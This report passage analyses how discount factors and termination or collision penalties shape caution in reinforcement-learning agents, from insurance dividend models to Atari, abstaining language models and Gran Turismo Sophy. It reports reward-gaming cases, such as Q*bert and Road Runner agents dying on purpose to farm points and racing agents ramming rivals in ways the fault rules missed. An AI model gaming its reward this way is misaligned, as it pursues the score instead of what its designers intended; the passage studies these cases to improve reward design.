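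Economists have tested whether people share this preference. Expected discounted utility, the standard model in economics, adds up discounted satisfaction much as an agent adds up discounted reward, and it also implies a preference for time lotteries. In *Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience*, DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment that offered subjects such choices with real incentives, and almost all of them violated the prediction. Three of the same economists wrote more cautiously in a later paper that the majority of individuals are not risk-seeking over time lotteries. A discounting agent that picks an unpredictable delivery route over a steady one with the same average time is therefore making a choice that many of its customers would not make.

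### Payouts until ruin

An old problem in insurance mathematics shows how large the effect of discounting can be. Actuaries had traditionally judged an insurer by its probability of ruin, the chance that its reserves ever fall below zero. *Optimality Results for Dividend Problems in Insurance*, by Albrecher and Thonhauser, explains that in the classical model a company that avoids ruin forever must accumulate unlimited reserves. Because this is unrealistic, Bruno de Finetti proposed in 1957 that the company should instead maximise the expected discounted sum of the dividends it pays shareholders before ruin. In this report's terms, dividends are the reward, ruin is termination, and the termination penalty is zero.

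In De Finetti's model, the reserve rises by 1 at each step with probability p, which is greater than one half, and otherwise falls by 1. He proved that the best plan is a barrier, under which the company pays out whatever would lift the reserve above some level K and pays nothing below it. As *Optimal Dividend Payment in De Finetti Models* (2020) points out, this caps the reserve at K and makes ruin certain. A run of K + 1 losses would bankrupt the company from any position, and given unlimited time such a run will occur.

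With p = 0.6, the formulas in that survey give the following results. The company starts with its reserve at the barrier.

| γ | Best barrier K | Average steps to ruin | Chance of ruin | Chance of ruin if it never paid dividends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.5 | 100% | 67% |
| 0.99 | 8 | 517 | 100% | 2.6% |
| 0.999 | 20 | about 75,000 | 100% | 0.02% |

A larger reserve protects future dividends but delays present ones. Each further unit of reserve adds less protection than the one before, because the risk of ruin is already small, but the cost of delay doesn't fall as much. For any γ below 1, there is therefore a reserve level beyond which paying out is better, and that level rises with γ.

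At γ = 0.999, the company lasts about 75 effective horizons on average under this plan, so someone who watched it for a few thousand steps would probably see no failure. The plan still gives up a 99.98 per cent chance of surviving forever, because ruin that far in the future has almost no weight in the discounted sum.

This also happens outside coin-toss models. *Some Optimisation Problems in Insurance with a Terminal Distribution Constraint* (2022) notes that the optimal dividend strategy makes ruin certain in many settings. When claims arrive at random times and vary in size, the optimal strategy can be a more complicated set of bands, but it still keeps the reserve bounded.

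The actuarial paper *Dividend maximization under consideration of the time value of ruin* (Thonhauser and Albrecher, 2007) modifies the classical objective in response to the criticism that it ignores how long the company stays solvent. The version in Thonhauser and Albrecher's later survey adds a constant stream of reward, Λ, for as long as the company is solvent. In discrete steps, a company ruined at step τ collects Λ(1 − γ^τ)/(1 − γ), which equals a constant minus a discounted penalty of Λ/(1 − γ) at ruin. A survival bonus of 1 per step at γ = 0.99 therefore has the same effect on the best plan as a termination penalty of 100.

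In the model with p = 0.6 and γ = 0.99, adding the penalty raises the best barrier from 8 to 13 and the average time to ruin from 517 steps to about 4,300. Each tenfold increase in the penalty raises the barrier by roughly five more units. Ruin is still certain for any finite penalty, because the penalty is discounted over time like every other reward. Albrecher and Thonhauser list several richer models in which a barrier is still optimal with the penalty, and the argument about bounded reserves applies to those too.

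A small bonus for survival may not raise the barrier at all. For a model with exponentially distributed amounts, *Optimal dividend payment under time of ruin contraint* (2014) gives conditions under which the best barrier stays at zero until the weight on survival passes a critical value, and then rises with that weight.

To make permanent survival possible, the company has to let its reserve grow without limit. It can do that by using a barrier that rises over time or by capping the probability of ruin. Another remedy lets shareholders inject capital when the reserve runs out. The best payout policy under a cap is awkward to compute because the dividends are discounted and the probability of ruin isn't. The reserve alone no longer contains enough information to choose the next payout. *Optimal Dividend Payment in De Finetti Models* describes a solution in which the company also tracks its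 remaining allowance of ruin probability and revises it after each gain or loss.

Discounting ruin at a lower rate than dividends can make a company's preferences inconsistent over time, so the plan that looks best today may not look best later. Strini and Thonhauser (2021), in *Time-inconsistent view on a dividend problem with penalty*, use separate discount rates for the two and therefore look for an equilibrium plan, one from which the company's later selves have no reason to depart. A barrier remains the best plan in *Balancing Shareholder Value and Financial Stability under a Reduced-Form Liquidation Model* (2026), where the company may pay dividends only when its surplus is above a set level. The barrier is at or above that level.

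### Separating patience from risk attitude

A single γ sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards, and it also affects the agent's choices about risk. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) lets the designer set time preference and risk attitude separately. The designer chooses a discount function, which needn't be exponential, and a risk measure to apply to the total discounted return.

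Their opening example is an 8 × 8 grid on which the agent can move only up or right. Six targets lie on the diagonal. Target 1 takes two moves to reach, target 2 takes four, and so on up to twelve. Each target pays one of two equally likely amounts, except target 4, which pays 20 for certain:

- target 1: 40 or 0
- target 2: 70 or 0
- target 3: 40 or 10
- target 4: 20
- target 5: 70 or 20
- target 6: 40 or 30

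Moghimi and colleagues combine three attitudes to risk with two discount functions and calculate the best target for each combination. They use the entropic risk measure, −(1/β) ln E[e^(−βG)], where G is the return and a larger β means stronger aversion to variability in the return.

| Attitude to risk in return | Exponential, γ = 0.8 | Hyperbolic, 1/(1 + t) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Target 2 | Target 1 |
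| Averse, β = 0.5 | Target 3 | Target 5 |
| More averse, β = 1.5 | Target 4 | Target 6 |

All six answers differ. Switching from exponential to hyperbolic discounting moves the neutral agent to a nearer target and both risk-averse agents to more distant ones. The first step of delay halves a reward's value under hyperbolic discounting, but reduces it by only 20 per cent under exponential discounting. From the fifth step onward, each step of hyperbolic discounting reduces the value by less than 20 per cent. A neutral agent therefore takes the gamble next to it, while a risk-averse agent that has already ruled out the nearby gambles continues to a safer or richer target.

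The example uses exact calculation on a tiny grid, with payoffs chosen so that the nearest targets aren't the safest. It shows that the two settings can interact this way, but not how often they do in practical tasks.

Even with separate settings for risk (β) and discounting (γ), discounting still affects risk attitude, because it shrinks distant stakes and the entropic measure is closer to neutral when stakes are small. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.8, an agent values a 50 per cent chance of 40 points at less than 9 per cent of its discounted mean when the gamble is one step away, and at 94 per cent when it is twenty steps away. The agent is therefore very cautious about the near future and close to neutral about the far future, which may be the opposite of what a designer worried about delayed catastrophes intended. Moghimi and colleagues use this tendency in tasks without a time limit. Their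 method follows the designer's preferences up to a chosen horizon, then switches to an ordinary risk-neutral policy, and they bound how much return this approximation loses.

A drawback of non-exponential discounting is that the agent's best action depends on how much time has passed. For example, an agent with hyperbolic preferences may take 1 dollar now over 1.10 dollars at the next step, yet prefer the 1.10 dollars when both are a year away. Moghimi and colleagues criticise Fedus and colleagues for using a policy that ignores time, and report better results on Atari games after taking time into account. Their agent also tracks accumulated reward, because the risk measure applies to the total.

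Economists separated attitudes to risk and time long before this, mainly because investors appeared more averse to risk than their willingness to shift spending between years would imply. Dillenberger, Gottlieb and Ortoleva (2025), in *Stochastic impatience and the separation of time and risk preferences*, show that the separation can have a drawback, using two lotteries over a permanent rise in spending. Lottery A gives an even chance of a 20 per cent rise from today or a 10 per cent rise from next year. Lottery B gives an even chance of a 10 per cent rise from today or a 20 per cent rise from next year. Lottery A pairs the bigger rise with the earlier date, and they call a preference for such pairings stochastic impatience. An ordinary discounter always prefers A, but A also has the wider spread of outcomes, because it contains both the best and the worst. With parameters from several well-known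 finance papers, the models that separate the two attitudes rank B above A.

An entropic agent can do the same. With γ = 0.9, suppose it chooses between an even chance of 20 points now or 10 points in ten steps, and an even chance of 10 points now or 20 points in ten steps. The mean discounted values are 11.7 and 8.5, so a risk-neutral agent takes the first. With β = 0.5, the entropic values are 4.9 and 8.0, so the entropic agent takes the second, where the larger prize comes later. DeJarnette and colleagues prove that, within a very broad class of models, an agent that refuses even one time lottery must violate stochastic impatience in some choice. A designer who wants an agent to dislike uncertain dates may therefore have to accept that it will sometimes prefer to get the larger prize later.

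### A low discount factor when data are scarce

The calculations above assume that the agent's estimates of the future are correct. When they are unreliable, a lower γ can make the agent usefully more careful. The clearest evidence comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. It may greatly overestimate an action that the recordings rarely contain, and it can't discover the mistake by trying the action. Bootstrapping then spreads the error, because the agent estimates the value of each situation from the estimated value of the next. A lower γ shrinks the error at each step.

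*On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) derives a bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the best one when the algorithm already includes some other form of caution. One part of the bound grows with 1/(1 − γ)² and shrinks as the recordings become more numerous or cover good behaviour better. Training with γ = 0.95 instead of 0.99 cuts the factor 1/(1 − γ)² from 10,000 to 400. The other part comes from optimising for the wrong horizon, and it grows as the training γ falls below the one the designer cares about. With few or poor recordings, lowering γ can reduce the first part by more than it increases the second.

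Lowering γ is also provably equivalent to planning for a particular worst case. Consider an agent that assumes the world might, with probability ε at every step, move it to any situation, and that prepares for the worst one. Its best policy is the same as that of an agent that trusts its model and discounts by (1 − ε)γ. This is because the worst situation has the same value whatever the agent was doing before, so it adds the same constant to every option and doesn't affect which is best. Going from γ = 0.99 to γ = 0.95 therefore has the same effect on the best policy as assuming a 4 per cent chance per step of landing in the worst situation.

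Hu and colleagues trained simulated robots to move using 50 recordings of medium quality, to which they added up to 100 fragments of random behaviour. Scores range roughly from 0 to 100 and are averaged over three runs. With the TD3+BC algorithm and 100 random fragments, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 raised the two-legged walker's score from 2.1 to 46.6. Without the random fragments, the same change reduced its score from 62.0 to 52.2. For another robot, the half-cheetah, the choice of γ hardly mattered with this algorithm. The best γ rose as the number of recordings increased.

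Hu and colleagues also tested a lower γ without the usual offline safeguards, using an algorithm with an ensemble of value estimates. Lowering γ raised the score from 3.6 to 97.1 on a task in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen. On a task that required moving an object to a target, the score stayed near zero at both settings. They consider γ a coarse tool because it affects well-documented actions as much as poorly documented ones, and they report that the best specialised algorithms do better. Their guarantee for using γ alone requires plenty of data. When data is scarce, their theory supports a lower γ only in addition to other safeguards.

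This caution protects against the agent's own estimation errors, not against crashes. The imagined worst case occurs with the same probability whatever the agent does, so it gives the agent no reason to avoid a dangerous action. Even if the recordings contain good evidence that a manoeuvre leads to a crash 100 steps later, the crash counts for only 37 per cent of its full size at γ = 0.99 and 0.6 per cent at γ = 0.95.

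## Termination and termination penalties

Even without a termination penalty, an agent with positive rewards loses γV when an episode ends. How strongly this deters it from failing depends partly on which events the designer counts as the end of an episode. Old video games show the effect of this choice, because researchers have trained agents on the same games with episodes that end at each lost life and with episodes that end only when the game is over.

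### Lost lives in Atari games

Many Atari 2600 games give the player several lives and end when the last one is lost. An experimenter can end a training episode when the game ends or each time the player loses a life. DeepMind's DQN, which popularised learning from Atari screens in 2015, ended training episodes at each lost life, although its test scores came from whole games.

The original paper said little about this choice. Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, rebuilt the program and compared ending episodes at each lost life with ending them only when the game was over. In Breakout, the agent improved much faster when episodes ended at each lost life. The other agent reached similar scores about halfway through training, but with much more variation. In Seaquest, a more complex game with longer episodes, ending episodes at each lost life gave significantly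 better scores throughout training.

DQN's learning rule helps explain the difference. It trains the estimated value of a move toward the reward plus the discounted estimated value of the next state, or toward the reward alone if the move ended the episode. When losing a life counts as an ending, the estimated value of a fatal move starts falling toward zero immediately. Otherwise, the move leads to a new life with nearly the same prospects, and the agent has to learn that lives are worth keeping through the rarer occasions when it loses its last one.

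With this signal, an agent that loses a life loses γV, which is finite and often small, so Roderick and colleagues overstate the penalty when they write that the signal essentially tells the agent to avoid losing a life "at all costs". DQN clips every reward to between −1 and 1, so V can't exceed 100 at γ = 0.99, and an agent that scores one point every 20 steps has a V of only about 5. In the exploration game Montezuma's Revenge, rewards can be several hundred steps apart. At γ = 0.99, a reward 300 steps away counts for 0.05 of its size, so an agent there loses almost nothing by dying, even if its episode ends. At γ = 0.999, the same reward counts for 0.74 of its size.

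Breakout is nearly ideal for this signal because staying alive and scoring are almost the same. Burda and colleagues point out that a reward of 1 for every step alive, with no information about the score, is enough to produce a high score.

Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) say in *Observe and Look Further* that ending episodes at each lost life "naturally makes the agent risk averse", because an action that ends the episode has a value of zero. Their agent learned partly from a human expert who had played on after losing lives, so they ended its episodes only when the game was over or after 50,000 steps. They also raised γ to 0.999 and changed the learning algorithm, so their scores don't isolate the effect of the episode boundary.

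Their description is right about survival, though the agent is still risk-neutral about its return within an episode. The gamble from the break-even calculation shows how much caution the episode boundary adds. The safe action earns 1, and the risky action earns 6 with a 5 per cent chance of death. Suppose that γ = 0.999, the player has three lives, and play resumes immediately after each death. If every death ends the episode, the agent loses 999 points by dying. It gambles only when that loss is below 100, so it always takes the safe action, and its expected return is 1,000.

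If only the third death ends the episode, a spare life is worth less than 100 points. The best policy gambles until one life is left and then plays safe, for an expected return of about 1,194. An agent that treats every life as its last earns about 16 per cent less over the whole game.

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, recommend ending episodes only when the game is over, not whenever the agent loses a life. They concede that agents then often struggle to learn the significance of losing a life, but they want researchers to use as little game-specific information as possible. They also cite earlier work in which using the loss of a life as a termination signal made an agent's performance worse. Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine*, a software framework for such experiments, switch this signal off by default for similar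 reasons. They object that an agent trained with it can't learn the true consequences of losing a life. In their tests, averaged over five runs, the signal improved scores in some of the simpler games, and the effect was larger for newer agents than for DQN.

Roderick and colleagues identify a related distortion in Breakout, where each life starts with the bricks the previous one left standing. If each life is treated as a separate episode, the agent expects no reward after losing a life, so it has no incentive to leave the board in a good state for the next one.

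Some of the difference in scores is unrelated to risk, because an agent can also score badly by getting stuck after it loses a life. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) describes games that resume after a lost life only when the player presses a particular key. An agent that hasn't learned to press it can stay stuck for a long time, filling its memory with useless experience, and this happens more when training continues past the lost life.

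Researchers have since begun telling the learning algorithm that the episode has ended when the agent loses a life, while letting the game continue so that the agent can practise the later stages. In *Beyond The Rainbow*, Clark, Towers and colleagues (2025) compared training with and without this signal on three Atari games, using three runs for the version that had it. They concluded that scores with the signal aren't comparable with scores without it. An apparent improvement between two Atari papers may therefore come partly from a change in what the agent loses when it dies.

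### When dying is cheap

If the game goes on after a death, with an expected return of V′, the cost of dying is only

D + γ(V − V′)

Ending the episode at each lost life sets V′ to zero. In an uninterrupted game, V′ may be almost as large as V, and sometimes it is larger, in which case the agent does better by losing a life.

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, found such a case in Q*bert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. They trained agents with an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to a policy, plays the game with each variant, and combines the variants that score best. They let episodes span several lives so that agents could learn strategies that extend beyond a single life.

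One agent gathered some points at the start of the game and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was right beside it and jumped off the platform. The enemy followed and died, which earned the agent enough points to win back the life it had just lost. The agent repeated this cycle over and over. Each cycle raised its score and left it with as many lives as before, so dying didn't have the usual drawback of leaving the player with fewer lives. A year earlier, Roderick and colleagues had written that it was difficult to imagine a situation where losing a life would be the best policy.

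In Road Runner, the player is a bird running from a coyote. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a trick that learning agents were already known to discover in the game. If the agent dies at a precise moment, it replays part of the first level, where it earns more than it would on the second.

The agent earns more on the first level because it hasn't yet learned to play the second, which takes a long time to master. V is the return the agent can expect with its present skill, so dying in the same position can lower a skilled player's expected return and raise a beginner's. Saunders and colleagues call the trick a local optimum that a human player would never be stuck in. An agent that keeps replaying the first level also gets little practice at the second, so V stays low and the agent continues to benefit from dying.

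Both agents pursued the objective they were given. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of exploits by AI systems, argues that such agents generally maximise the feedback they receive, and attributes the failure to using the game score as a substitute for what the researchers want. In these two games, ending training episodes at each lost life would probably have removed the incentive, because rewards collected after the death would no longer have counted.

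An agent can also learn to use death as a shortcut. Go-Explore, the exploration method in *First return, then explore* (2020), returns to promising places and explores from there. In Montezuma's Revenge, one version learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or to get back to a room's entrance more quickly. It then often reached the treasure room at the end of the level with no lives to spare, and a bug in the Atari software stops a player on the last life from advancing. To avoid the bug, the researchers ended this version's episodes at the first death, which also prevented the agent from using death as a shortcut.

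The alternative is to reward the agent for gaining a life and penalize it for losing one. Clark and colleagues trained an agent on the last level of Super Mario Galaxy with a reward of 1 for gaining a life, a penalty of 1 for losing one, and rewards for progress. The episode ended when the agent ran out of lives or reached the end of the level. The agent learned to complete the level consistently. However, a reward and penalty of equal size wouldn't discourage a cycle like the one in Q*bert, because they cancel out. The penalty would have to exceed the reward by more than the agent otherwise gains from a cycle.

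### How large a penalty must be

Three sets of results, under different assumptions, give thresholds for a termination penalty that guarantees caution when the loss of future reward isn't enough to do so.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* proposes a concrete termination penalty, in which the agent receives −C at every step forever after a failure. The designer lists the states that count as failures. Some other states lead to failure whatever the agent does, such as when a car is too close to a pedestrian and moving too fast to stop in time. H is the largest number of steps the agent can take between entering such a state and failing. For a car, H is at most the number of steps it needs to stop.

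The proof compares the most attractive mistake with the least attractive safe choice. At best, the mistake earns the maximum reward r_max for H steps before the penalties begin, which is worth

[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ)

At worst, the safe choice earns the minimum reward r_min forever, which is worth r_min/(1 − γ). Making the first quantity smaller than the second gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

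For rewards between 0 and 1, this simplifies to C > 1/γᴴ − 1. With γ = 0.99, the thresholds are as follows.

| Steps from mistake to failure (H) | Penalty per step after failure (C) | Equivalent one-time penalty (D) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | about 15,100 |

The agent receives the penalty C at every step after the failure, so the last column gives the discounted total, C/(1 − γ), which is 100 times C at this discount factor. A designer who ended the episode with a single penalty of 0.11 would be setting it 100 times too low for this guarantee.

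The other easy mistake is to misjudge H. If failure can come 100 steps after the error and the designer assumes 10, the penalty is about 16 times too small. H is counted in steps, so it grows with the decision rate. For a car that needs five seconds to stop, going from 10 to 20 decisions a second without changing γ raises the threshold from 0.65 to 1.7 per step.

These figures are for the worst case, in which the mistake earns full reward until the moment of failure and safe behavior earns nothing, so most tasks need a smaller C. A survival bonus of b, added to every reward before failure, raises both r_max and r_min by b and so lowers the required C by exactly b. With H = 10, a bonus of 0.11 per step reduces the required C to about zero, so ending the episode on failure is enough.

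In the experiments, three of the four simulated robots normally receive a bonus for staying upright, which the researchers removed so that the task reward would not already encode the safety goal. The remaining reward was for moving forward, minus a small deduction for effort. They set γ = 0.99 and H = 10 and recalculated C after every episode from the highest and lowest rewards seen so far. The agent planned with a learned model of its surroundings. It had far fewer failures than several existing safe-learning methods that lacked such a model, and it earned comparable rewards. The theory calls for judging each action by the worst outcome possible under the model, but this made the agent too conservative, so the researchers averaged over the model's predictions instead.

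*Safe Value Functions* proves a more general result for deterministic worlds. If the agent starts somewhere from which it can avoid failure forever, then under mild conditions any large enough finite penalty makes the best policy both safe and as good at the task as any other safe policy.

Once the penalty is large enough to give every unsafe policy a lower expected return than the best safe one, increasing it further doesn't change which policy is optimal, because policies that never fail never incur it. Very large penalties can make learning harder, however, so the practical advice is to use the smallest penalty that is large enough, though this minimum is often impossible to calculate.

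The same reasoning applies in a random environment if some policy has no chance of failing. In Queue of Cars with γ = 0.8, a crash penalty of 0.25 (a quarter of the exit reward) makes the best driver wait until the last slot to overtake, which reduces the chance of a crash from 65 to 11 per cent. With any penalty above a third of the exit reward, the driver never overtakes and still always reaches the exit.

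### When nothing is certain to be safe

Often no policy is free of risk. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, deal with this by defining a safe policy as one that minimises the probability of failure from every starting point, whatever the task rewards. They consider tasks without discounting, in which the agent must eventually reach some end state, either a safe one or an unsafe one. Their threshold, which they call the Minmax penalty, is

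(highest reward − lowest reward) × diameter / controllability

or the size of the lowest reward, if that is a larger penalty.

The diameter is the largest average episode length across all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish. It matters because the longer an episode is, the more step penalties the agent can avoid by failing early. Controllability measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. It is the smallest difference in that chance between two policies, which only makes sense if we ignore pairs that are equally safe. It is 1 in a fully predictable environment and approaches 0 as outcomes become more random.

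Their example is a chain of four states in which the agent loses 1 point per move. An unsafe end state is one move from the start, and the goal is two moves away. If entering the unsafe state loses only the usual 1 point, the best policy goes straight there because that ends the losses soonest. When moves are predictable, the diameter is 2 and the controllability is 1, so the threshold is 2, and with any larger penalty the agent goes to the goal. If moves become so random that the controllability falls to 0.2, the fall alone makes the threshold five times larger. The penalty has to be larger because the agent's choices have less effect on where it ends up.

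The threshold is better understood as protection against the least favourable task reward than as a minimum for every task reward. Nangue Tasse and colleagues state that any smaller penalty produces an unsafe policy for every task reward, which can't be right if taken literally. An agent that chooses once between a safe exit worth 1 point and an unsafe exit worth nothing picks the safe exit without any penalty, although the formula gives a minimum penalty of 1.

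Calculating the diameter and controllability exactly requires knowing how every policy would behave, which is impractical in large tasks. Their algorithm instead estimates the penalty during training as the gap between the highest and lowest values the agent has predicted so far. They compared penalties from 0 to 5 in a small grid with a patch of lava, where random moves replaced a quarter of the agent's moves, and found that large penalties slowed learning.

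None of these thresholds guarantees that a safe policy is useful. For example, a delivery robot might be able to stay at home for no reward, take a fast route that earns 1 point per trip with a 1 per cent chance of destroying the robot, or take a slow route that earns 0.5 points per trip with a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying it. With γ = 0.99, the best policy depends on the termination penalty as follows.

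| Penalty D | Best policy | Chance of surviving 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 12 | Always take the fast route | 37% |
| About 12 to 500 | Always take the slow route | 90% |
| Above 500 | Stay at home | 100% |

If the fast route destroyed the robot every time, a penalty of about 1 would stop it from taking that route, consistent with the deterministic bound. With a 1 per cent risk, the same penalty lowers the robot's average return by only 0.01 points per trip, and it keeps taking the fast route. To rule out even the slow route, the penalty has to reach 500, which is the route's reward of 0.5 divided by its risk of 0.001. Halving that risk would double the penalty needed. A designer who wants no failures at all therefore needs the largest penalties to rule out the useful actions with the lowest risk.

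When the penalty is above 500, the robot stays at home, which satisfies the definitions of safety. This policy has the lowest chance of failure, and it is the best policy that never fails because it is the only one. The guarantee that larger penalties do no harm still holds in this sense, but the robot makes no deliveries. In a task where every episode has to end, the equivalent behaviour is to take a harmless exit that accomplishes nothing.

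For this robot, the useful penalties are all below the threshold, where they discourage risk without ruling it out. If losing the robot is really as bad as losing 50 points' worth of deliveries, D = 50 reflects that loss, and the robot takes the slow route and is still occasionally destroyed. Anyone who sets a collision penalty for a vehicle that can't be made perfectly safe also has to decide how much other reward would offset a collision, whether or not they think of it that way.

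### Answer or abstain

Language models face a one-step version of this choice when they can either answer a question or say that they don't know. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs D and abstaining earns 0. If the model is right with probability c, answering is worth

c − (1 − c)D

which is positive only if c > D/(1 + D). There is no continuation value because the task ends either way, so D alone determines how cautious the best policy is.

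With D = 0, as in an ordinary test that gives no marks for wrong answers or blanks, a model should answer every question it has any chance of getting right. Kalai and colleagues proposed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that tests should penalise errors and state the required confidence in the instructions. A penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50 per cent, and a penalty of 9 to 90 per cent. The paper pairs a threshold of 75 per cent with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives a penalty of 3 for that threshold. A penalty of 2 corresponds to about 67 per cent.

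A higher penalty reduces wrong answers partly by preventing right ones. Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions, and its confidence is accurate and spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent.

| Penalty D | Answers above | Right answers | Wrong answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 375 | 125 | 500 |
| 3 | 75% | 219 | 31 | 750 |
| 9 | 90% | 95 | 5 | 900 |

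Raising the penalty D from 3 to 9 prevents 26 wrong answers but also loses 124 right ones. That may be worthwhile for questions about drug doses but not for cooking suggestions. No finite penalty guarantees that the model will avoid errors unless it stops answering every question on which it has some doubt. Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty might reflect likely real-world harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users.

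Training with one fixed penalty builds a single threshold into the model. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two earlier methods that do this: TruthRL, which trains with a penalty of 1, and Reinforced Hesitation, which trains a separate model for each penalty. The paper's own method, RLEC, instead trains one model to follow a confidence target stated in the prompt, so users can decide how cautious the model should be. RLEC supports fine control of the target and largely preserves the model's general abilities.

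The calculation depends on how accurately the model estimates c. If a model is 90 per cent confident but right only 70 per cent of the time, it will answer at D = 3 and lose an average of 0.2 points per question, when it should have abstained. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, using the probabilities it assigned to its answers, rescaled to match its accuracy. This measure had a correlation of −0.97 with the model's error rate. GPT-4o also abstained less often as its confidence rose, even when the instructions gave no threshold. A model that stops abstaining at about 60 per cent confidence behaves as if a wrong answer loses 1.5 times as many points as a right one gains, even if nobody chose that penalty.

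## Failure penalties in racing and driving

A racing driver can't eliminate the risk of a collision without giving up the race, so the penalty used to train a racing agent must discourage crashes without discouraging overtaking. In some of the systems described here, a collision ends the training episode. In others, the agent loses points and drives on. It then keeps most of its expected future reward, so the penalty has to provide nearly all of the deterrent.

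### Why Gran Turismo Sophy would not overtake

Gran Turismo Sophy is a learned driver for the PlayStation racing game Gran Turismo Sport. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes its reward as a hand-tuned sum of several terms. The main term is progress, measured as the metres the car has advanced along the track since the last decision. Other terms penalise leaving the track, touching a wall and letting the tyres slip. The agent makes ten decisions per second and has a γ of 0.9896, which gives an effective horizon of about 96 steps, or just under ten seconds.

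The progress reward made the agent fast, but behind a fast enough opponent it learned to follow and collect large rewards rather than risk a collision by overtaking. The break-even rule suggests that the gain from overtaking was too small to justify the risk. Suppose the agent is following a car at 200 km/h, which earns it about 5.6 metres of progress per step, and overtaking would let it drive 1 per cent faster from then on. The extra speed would gain about 5.3 metres of discounted progress, whereas a crash that stopped the car for five seconds would lose about 217 metres. If we ignore the other reward terms, overtaking increases the expected return only if it adds less than about 2.5 percentage points to the risk of such a crash.

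Wurman and colleagues added a reward for each metre the agent gained on a nearby opponent and an equal penalty for each metre it lost. The reward applied from 40 metres behind the opponent to 20 metres ahead. If those metres counted as much as metres of progress, the gain in the example would double and the acceptable risk would rise to about 5 per cent. The penalty gave the agent a reason to defend its position and kept it from profiting by repeatedly dropping back and passing again.

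### Penalising collisions with and without fault

A collision doesn't end a race in this game. The agent loses time from the contact and takes any penalty, so its loss has the same form as for a lost life in Atari, D + γ(V − V′). If the agent is rewarded for passing, V′ can exceed V, because pushing a rival backward lets the agent gain ground.

Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes how the agents behaved as the developers changed the collision penalty.

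| What the penalty covered | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Any contact | Sometimes braked near opponents or gave way to them |
| Any contact, with a very large penalty | Pulled off to the side, waited for the others to pass and then drove alone |
| Only contact that hand-written rules blamed on the agent | Pushed opponents out of the way and blocked them aggressively |
| Any contact, with a small penalty, plus more for the worst kinds | Raced competitively without being disqualified |

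The developers trained the second agent to demonstrate the effect clearly. It behaved like the delivery robot that stays at home when the termination penalty is too high. An agent that is penalized for every contact, including contact that an opponent causes, can avoid the penalty only by keeping away from other cars.

The obvious remedy was to penalise only collisions that were the agent's fault. In this sport, human judges called stewards decide who is to blame, and their decisions depend heavily on context. The developers had too few labelled collisions to train a program to predict those decisions, so they wrote rules by hand. With every version of the rules, the agents learned to hit opponents in ways that went unpenalised. D is zero for such a collision, so any gain in position makes it worthwhile. Stewards and test drivers judged these policies much too aggressive. Just over a week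 before the first public event, in July 2021, the agents drove so badly in an internal test that, according to the feedback, they would be thrown out of the real event.

The developers then returned to penalising every contact, but kept that penalty small and added two more selective ones. One grows with the square of the speed at which the agent runs into the car ahead. The other applies only on the Circuit de la Sarthe, the fastest of the three tracks, and penalises collisions the agent probably caused, such as sideswiping a rival on a straight. Wurman and colleagues had first tried raising the general penalty on that track, but this made the agent "very timid".

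The selective penalties deter the agent's own mistakes while adding less to the expected penalty for driving close to rivals. Suppose that driving alongside a rival carries a 1 per cent chance of contact caused by the agent and a 3 per cent chance of contact caused by the rival. With a general penalty of 100 for any contact, the expected penalty is 4 points. Raising the general penalty to 200 increases this to 8. Adding a separate penalty of 100 for contact the agent causes increases it only to 5, yet deters the agent's own mistakes just as strongly. The general penalty is still needed to cover collisions that the selective rules miss.

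The first agents became timid when they were penalised for any contact, but the final agents did not. Sony AI attributes the difference to better driving and better training opponents, both of which reduce p in the break-even rule. If an agent has a 20 per cent chance of contact when it overtakes, it loses an average of 20 points per attempt to a penalty of 100. Once it has learned to overtake with a 2 per cent chance of contact, the average loss falls to 2 points. A penalty that suits a skilled driver can therefore stop a beginner from overtaking at all.

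The opponents used in training also changed the agents' behaviour when the reward stayed the same. Sony AI trained five agents against each of three groups of opponents and raced them against the final version of Sophy. Agents trained only against the game's built-in drivers got middling scores and caused many collisions. Agents trained against aggressive drivers stayed away from other cars and weren't competitive. Agents trained with a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved learned ones scored best and had the fewest questionable collisions. Each set of agents had learned a different estimate of the danger of being near another car.

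### The ablation and the two races

Wurman and colleagues tested the collision penalties by retraining agents without the any-contact penalty or without any collision penalties, and comparing them with agents trained on the full reward. Teams of four retrained agents raced four copies of the October 2021 version of Sophy over seven laps of Sarthe, ten times for each agent. They recorded team points and "questionable collisions", a rough measure of contact that stewards might penalise. The agents were notably more aggressive with fewer penalties, and test drivers and stewards considered every version without the full set of penalties much too unsportsmanlike.

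This is good evidence that the penalties restrained the agents, because the experimenters deliberately changed the reward and retrained them. A different ablation, in time trials without opponents, shows that a penalty doesn't have to make an agent slower. Agents trained without the penalty for leaving the track left it more often and had slower lap times.

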